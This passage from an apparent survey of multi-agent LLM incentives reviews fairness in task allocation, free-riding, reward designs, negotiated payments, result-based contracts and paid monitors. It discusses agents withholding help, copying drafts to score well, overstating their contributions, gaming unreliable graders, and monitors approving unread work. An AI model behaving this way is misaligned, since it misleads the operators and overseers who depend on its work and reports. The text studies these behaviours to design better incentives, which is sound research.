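*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models handle this conflict. Each model had to distribute a series of 50 questions among twelve smaller models of very different ability. The researchers measured efficiency as correct answers relative to tokens used, and fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each smaller model received. The overall score is the product of the two. The next table compares the best and worst of the 20 models with three simple rules.

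| Who chooses | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: the recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the most efficient recipients so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |

Both deliberate rules beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them. The comparison may have disadvantaged the models, which date from 2025, because they saw only the last three turns of history, while the rules used running totals. Some of the stronger general-purpose models also relied heavily on each recipient's initial ratings and gave too little weight to its actual performance. A team that wants to use its most capable agent should therefore judge ability by recent results on the current task.

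Which rule wins depends on how the score combines fairness and efficiency. Multiplying them means that doubling one makes up for halving the other. If the score used the square root of fairness instead, the most efficient recipients would win by about 61 to 38. An operator whose customers care only about correct answers would prefer a threefold gain in efficiency to an even spread of tasks.

Shi and colleagues also treat each task as a benefit, like a job offered to someone who wants work. When tasks use up an operator's computing and the pay is fixed, a task is a burden, and the recipient with the most tasks is the worst off. The Gini coefficient is the same in both cases, so an auditor has to establish whether the parties want more of what is being counted before using it.

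The conflict is much smaller when a team decides separately who does the work and who gets paid. In the $40 example, the strong agent can do all the tasks, and the team can use the $40 saved to pay that agent's operator for the extra work. The weak agent's operator has no grounds to complain about being left out unless it was promised work or never had a chance to show what its agent could do. Giving every agent an occasional trial task would address the second complaint and show when a weak agent has improved enough to take on more.

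## Changing rewards and rules so that contributing pays

A fair split of the reward does not necessarily give agents a reason to work harder. An operator that finds free-riding can change the agents' instructions, what they see, what they earn, the order they work in, or the contract with the company that runs them. The table lists these options roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

| Change | Problem it suits |
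|---|---|
| Spell out the steps each agent should take | Agents that misunderstand the job, or forget to ask, send or submit |
| Hide teammates' results | Agents that treat the team's work as a contest |
| Pay a bonus for each item of help | Able agents that withhold help |
| Have agents work in turn and train them on a new reward | Agents whose training reward favours holding back |
| Let agents negotiate payments | Agents with separate payoffs, where one bears a burden for another |
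| Pay an outside operator by result | Hidden savings on models and tokens |
| Shrink the team or pay a monitor | Work that is hard to trace to one agent |

None of these helps with a redundant role, which the operator should simply remove.

### Instructions, hidden results and a small bonus

Yadav and colleagues tested three small changes in their team of ten agents, where sharing information is free:

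- *A protocol.* The prompt told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever teammates asked for, and submit each task as soon as they could.
- *Hidden results.* The prompt no longer showed teammates' revenues, public system messages or the agent's own earlier private notes.
- *A bonus.* An agent earned $1,000 for each item it truthfully sent, a tenth of the $10,000 that a finished task earned.

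| Model | Tasks finished with no change | Protocol | Hidden results | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | +82.6% | +22.1% | +190.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | +99.3% | +48.8% | +74.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | +78.0% | +26.2% | +46.8% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | +25.3% | +29.4% | +19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | +20.6% | +3.5% | +9.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | +64.4% | +113.6% | +20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | +5.9% | −15.0% | −4.7% |
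| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | +2.4% | +0.5% | +1.1% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help agents that lack competence and bonuses help agents that lack willingness. The results for o3 fit this well, but the automation test had suggested that GPT-5-mini was unwilling to share, and it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol also tells agents to send what teammates ask for, so it may address unwillingness as well as incompetence. It costs almost nothing and no model's average fell with it, so an operator can reasonably try it before deciding which of the two an agent lacks.

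The effect of hiding results is harder to interpret, because the researchers removed three things at once. Agents may have become less competitive, or they may have stopped rereading their old notes about bargaining. Claude Sonnet 4's 15% drop, from an average of 132 tasks to 112, may also be due to chance, because the second figure is uncertain by about 22 tasks either way.

The bonus could encourage useless sharing. An agent could send the same item repeatedly, so the environment ignored duplicates and gave no bonus for them. Some agents did start sending items that nobody had requested, which could be very useful in this environment. If every agent sent everything it held to everyone in the first round, each could finish both of its tasks in every later round. The team would then finish about 380 tasks, far more than the supposed optimum of 204. In a working team, however, reading unrequested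 material uses tokens and can distract an agent, so it would be safer to reward only items that a teammate requested and then used in a finished task.

The bonuses also came from outside the team's revenue, but in a real team the operator would have to pay them. Since each task needs four random items, o3's team needed at least about 300 transfers to complete its 100 tasks with the bonus. At $1,000 per transfer, the operator would pay at least about $300,000 for 66 extra tasks worth $656,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro's team needed about 440 transfers, which would cost about $440,000 for fewer than two extra tasks, worth $18,000. A bonus is therefore worth paying only to agents that a test has shown to be withholding help.

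A bonus in a prompt also works only if the model responds to it. It could hardly change the behavior of a model like Fable 5, which nearly always helped in Malenfant's private-share test, even when helping left it worse off. Rewards that a developer logs but neither shows to the model nor uses to train it can't affect what it does.

### Taking turns under a new reward

Where a developer trains the agents, the training reward can include each agent's own work as well as the team's result. *Everyone Contributes!* proposes a method of this kind called MAC-SPGG, for Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game. The agents work one after another. Each sees either the previous agent's output or all earlier outputs, and the last agent's output is the team's answer. An evaluator scores every output. In the published version, each agent's reward is

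−own cost + (*ρ* ÷ *n*) × team score + *γ* × (own score ÷ *B*) × team score − *P* if the team fails.

Here *n* is the number of agents, *ρ* sets the size of the shared gain, and *γ* sets the size of the bonus. If the team's score is below the threshold *B*, the team fails and every agent receives the penalty *P*.

The proof in the August 2025 version of *Everyone Contributes!* uses a different bonus, *γ* × (previous agent's score ÷ *B*) × own score, which rewards an agent for building on good earlier work. It also treats the team's score as the sum of the agents' scores, which makes it possible to work out an example by hand.

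Suppose three agents can each contribute up to 1 unit, and each unit costs its agent 1. Let *ρ* be 1.8, *γ* 1.5 and *B* 1. The shared gain returns 0.6 per unit, so before any bonus an agent loses 0.4 on each unit it contributes. Backward induction means solving the game from the last move to the first:

1. The third agent's bonus per unit is 1.5 times the second agent's contribution. If the second agent gave at least 0.267, the bonus covers the loss of 0.4, and the third agent gives everything.
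2. By the same arithmetic, the second agent gives everything if the first gave at least 0.267.
3. The first agent has nobody before it and earns no bonus. It gives 0.267, because that is just enough to make the second agent give everything.

The researchers' own numerical solution is also 0.267, 1 and 1. The first agent still free-rides in this example, which is meant to illustrate cooperation. It ends with a payoff of 1.09, while the second agent contributes almost four times as much and ends with 0.76.

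Everyone contributes fully if the shared gain is larger. With *ρ* at 3.6, each unit an agent contributes returns 1.2 units to that agent. The third agent therefore contributes everything whatever the others did, so the second does best to contribute everything too, and so does the first. Since each agent has only one best choice at every stage, this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium (a set of strategies in which every choice is a best response, even after unexpected moves).

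The theorem sets three conditions:

- *ρ* ÷ *n* must exceed the cost of the last bit of effort for every agent.
- The bonus must be large enough to cover any cost that the shared gain does not.
- The penalty must exceed anything an agent could save by letting the team fail.

In the example, the first condition alone is enough. There is no dilemma when each unit returns more to the contributor than it costs, as in a public goods game whose multiplier exceeds the number of players. A developer who awards points can choose any *ρ*, but companies that split a customer's fee can't. Holmström identified this difficulty.

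The published bonus depends on both an agent's own score and the team's, so the first agent can earn it too. With the example's original numbers, it makes full effort worthwhile for all three agents. But it rewards the quality of an agent's output even when another agent did the work. An agent that receives a good draft could copy it and get a high score while saving tokens. Rewards for the difference an agent makes, such as the influence rewards described earlier, address this copying more directly.

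A different drawback of the penalty is that it punishes honest agents for a teammate's failure. With *ρ* at 3.6, the theorem requires a penalty of more than 3.7. If honest mistakes make a team fail one task in five, a penalty of that size takes an average of 0.74 per task from agents that did nothing wrong. In training, it also lowers the reward for good work in a failed attempt, so agents need more attempts to learn which behaviour caused the failure. Outside companies might leave the team. Since the shared gain alone is enough in the example, a developer could drop the penalty or apply it only to agents caught skipping work on planted tasks.

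The experiments used three small models, SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, run in that order. A controller trained on the reward chose each model's generation settings. The table compares the team's accuracy, in per cent, with that of other ensembles, which combine several models' answers.

| System | Programming | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, with worked examples | 72.6 | 70 | 92 |
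| Majority vote | Not applicable | 71 | 84 |
| Debate | Not applicable | 66 | 86 |
| CAMEL, with fixed roles | 48.8 | 42 | 88 |
| ECON, with a coordinator | 70.7 | 64 | 89 |
| MAC-SPGG, seeing the previous output | 67.1 | 75 | 95 |
| MAC-SPGG, seeing all earlier outputs | 73.8 | 69 | 93 |

MAC-SPGG used fewer tokens per task than the other ensembles, and the fewest when each agent saw only the previous output. This saving probably comes from the single pass through the team, so it is not evidence that the agents free-rode less.

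Switching on the mechanism raised the mixed team's mathematics score from 79% to 93% when agents saw only the previous output, and from 77% to 96% when they saw everything. But Qwen3-8B alone scored 92% with worked examples, so most of the gain made up for the harm done by putting the models in a sequence. The researchers also did not train a comparison team on the final score alone, so the improvement may come from training in general rather than from this reward.

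When the smallest model went last, the team's mathematics score was 61% to 72%, compared with 90% to 96% in the other orders. Rewarding effort does not make a weak model capable of a demanding job, so the developer should put a stronger model last.

### Letting agents negotiate payments

Agents with separate payoffs may need to pay one another. In the escape room described earlier, both agents are better off if the one that escapes pays the one that pulls the lever any amount between 1 and 10, and a payment of 5.5 splits the gain equally.

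Hua and colleagues built Shapley-Coop to help agents reach such agreements. It has two stages.

1. *Pricing during the task.* Each agent estimates what the team could earn if everyone cooperated, and judges whether its own planned action would help or harm the others. It then asks for payment if the action would help them, or offers compensation if it would harm them.
2. *Redistribution after the task.* Each agent estimates its own contribution and proposes a division of the reward. The others accept, reject or make a counteroffer.

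In the escape room, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed when they could not negotiate, and ordinary negotiation worked only sometimes. Pricing made them cooperate, but the first agent to reach a deal could take an unfairly large share. Adding redistribution brought the payoffs close to an equal split.

A harder test was a game in which four heroes had ten turns to defeat a boss. Attacking earned a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the boss's attack earned only 0.5. According to the paper's tables, which cover nine games with each method, the heroes never did enough damage to defeat the boss with ordinary negotiation. With Shapley-Coop they did enough in eight games, partly because they protected each other far more often. Shapley-Coop's final shares were within 3 percentage points of the researchers' estimates of each hero's contribution, whereas pricing alone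 produced errors of up to 6.3 percentage points.

The results were less accurate in a simulated software company, where contributions are harder to count. The researchers calculated a fair range for each role's reward from its code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. On a simple health calculator, the programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code but received 25% of the reward, below its fair range of 30.9% to 47.1%. The chief technology officer also received 25%, more than twice the top of its range of 5.0% to 11.7%. Across two projects, five of the twelve shares fell outside their ranges. Hua and colleagues call most of the gaps minor, but a company would care if it received half of what it had earned or paid a partner twice what it owed.

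These errors are unsurprising because the agents estimate their own contributions and then argue about them. In the other project, a painting program, the programmer asked for 40%, arguing that "Without me, no app exists", and the chief executive initially asked for 20% for approving the project. A persuasive agent could easily earn more than a hard-working one. The tests did not include an agent that deliberately lied about its work, though a self-interested agent has reason to do so.

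It would be safer to let agents negotiate prices before the work starts and to base any later division on an independent measure of contribution. Someone outside the team should also hold the money, because an agent that has already collected 10 for escaping has no selfish reason to hand over the 5.5 it promised.

### Paying an outside operator by result

Flat fees give a provider an incentive to skimp on quality, and payment per token gives it an incentive to produce needlessly long answers. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a contract that pays the provider a share of the result's value. The customer can see the quality of the result, but not which model the provider used or how many tokens it allowed.

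In their model, accuracy rises with the number of tokens and then levels off:

accuracy = *M* × (1 − e^(−*kx*)).

*M* is the highest accuracy the language model can reach, *k* is how quickly it gets there, and *x* is the number of tokens after an initial stretch that produces no correct answers. The provider earns its reward share, *α*, of the result and pays a price *c* for each token. It should keep adding tokens until its share of the extra accuracy no longer covers their price, which gives

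*x* = ln(*α* × *M* × *k* ÷ *c*) ÷ *k*.

A larger share therefore leads the provider to use more tokens. It can also lead the provider to switch to a better model, because the extra accuracy becomes worth more to it.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to real models. In one comparison on competition mathematics, the provider could use the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 or the 3-billion-parameter version, whose tokens cost four times as much. The larger model became more profitable at a share of 36.7%, where the fitted curves show accuracy jumping from about 47% to 70%.

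The customer does better by paying the provider enough to switch from the small model. If the provider will use the small model anyway, the customer's best offer is a share of about 14%. The customer then keeps 86% of the value of a service that is right 43% of the time, which is worth 37 on a scale where perfect accuracy at no charge is worth 100. With a share of 36.7%, the provider switches, and the customer keeps 63.3% of the value of a service that is right 70% of the time, which is worth about 45.

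Ten of the fourteen pairs of models had a switching point, at shares from 25.5% to 73.1%. The researchers mostly chose token prices that would produce a switch, so these figures are not typical of the market. In two other pairs, the better model was more profitable at every share that made any work worthwhile. In the remaining two, the provider would not have switched even if paid the full value of the result, because the extra accuracy was worth less than it cost. In that case, the cheaper model is the efficient choice, as long as the provider hasn't promised the better one.

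To test the theory, Sreenivas and Larson had a simple learning algorithm play the provider. It usually learned to switch within about 15% of the predicted share. A strong language model in the same role broadly picked the right model but not the right number of tokens. The contract is therefore more likely to work on a company that adjusts its settings to raise its profit than on a model that only reads about the payment in a prompt.

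Paying by result is harder in a team. If three providers each need 36.7% of the value of the same result, the customer would have to pay 110% of what the result is worth. The customer can avoid this by buying a separate piece of work from each provider, if it can judge each piece on its own. The main analysis assumes that checking is free and accurate. If the customer uses an unreliable grader, providers have a reason to produce whatever gets a high grade, even if the work is poor.

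### Smaller teams and paid monitors

When the customer sees only the team's total output, one agent's effort is hard to distinguish from chance. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, analyses this problem mathematically. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus for every unit of the team's measured output. The measurement becomes less reliable as the team grows, and the agents dislike uncertain pay. The best bonus is then

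*b* = *q* ÷ (1 + *r* × *c* × *G*(*n*) × *σ*²).

Here *q* is the value of a unit of output, *r* is how much the agents dislike risk, *c* is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and *G*(*n*) × *σ*² is the measurement noise in a team of *n* agents.

Suppose the noise grows with the square of the team's size and *r* × *c* × *σ*² is 0.01. The best team has ten agents, each with a bonus of half of *q*. If *σ*² quadruples and the team stays at ten, the best bonus falls to a fifth of *q*. But if the operator cuts the team to five, the best bonus is still half of *q*. Ray concludes that operators should respond to poor measurement mainly by changing the size of the team. The bonus stays exactly the same only if the noise grows as a power of the team's size, as it does here.

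If this were applied to outside companies, ten agents that each earn half the value of every unit the team produces would together receive five times what the team earns. The operator could afford this only by charging each agent a large fixed fee to take part. Ray also extends the results to agents whose performance is measured individually, which would avoid this problem.

An operator could instead pay a monitor to make the measurement more reliable, but the monitor may free-ride too. In Ray's model, nobody can see how much the monitor spends on checking, so it also receives a bonus based on the team's measured output. It checks because careless measurement would make its pay less certain, and with a flat fee it would not check. The best bonus for the monitor is the square root of half the sum of the workers' squared bonuses. For eight workers with equal bonuses, this is twice each worker's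 bonus.

These results are theoretical, and the monitor's motive in the model is fragile because uncertain pay would give a company with thousands of small jobs little reason to check. Ray's monitor also cannot lie or approve work it hasn't read.

Paying a monitor for each planted error it finds avoids both problems. Suppose one draft in fifty contains a planted error, the rest are sound, and reading a draft costs the monitor 10 cents. The monitor earns $8 for each planted error it catches and loses 20 cents for each sound draft it rejects. A careful monitor that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound drafts nets about 2 cents per draft. A monitor that doesn't read the drafts earns nothing if it approves them all and loses about 4 cents per draft if it rejects them all.

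If only one draft in a hundred contained an error, the monitor would lose money at these prices by reading carefully and would do better to approve everything. An operator that plants fewer errors therefore has to pay more for each one. If an outside company runs the monitor, the payment should go to that company, since it decides how many tokens the monitor may use for reading. If the operator runs the monitor itself, it can use the same payments as a training reward.
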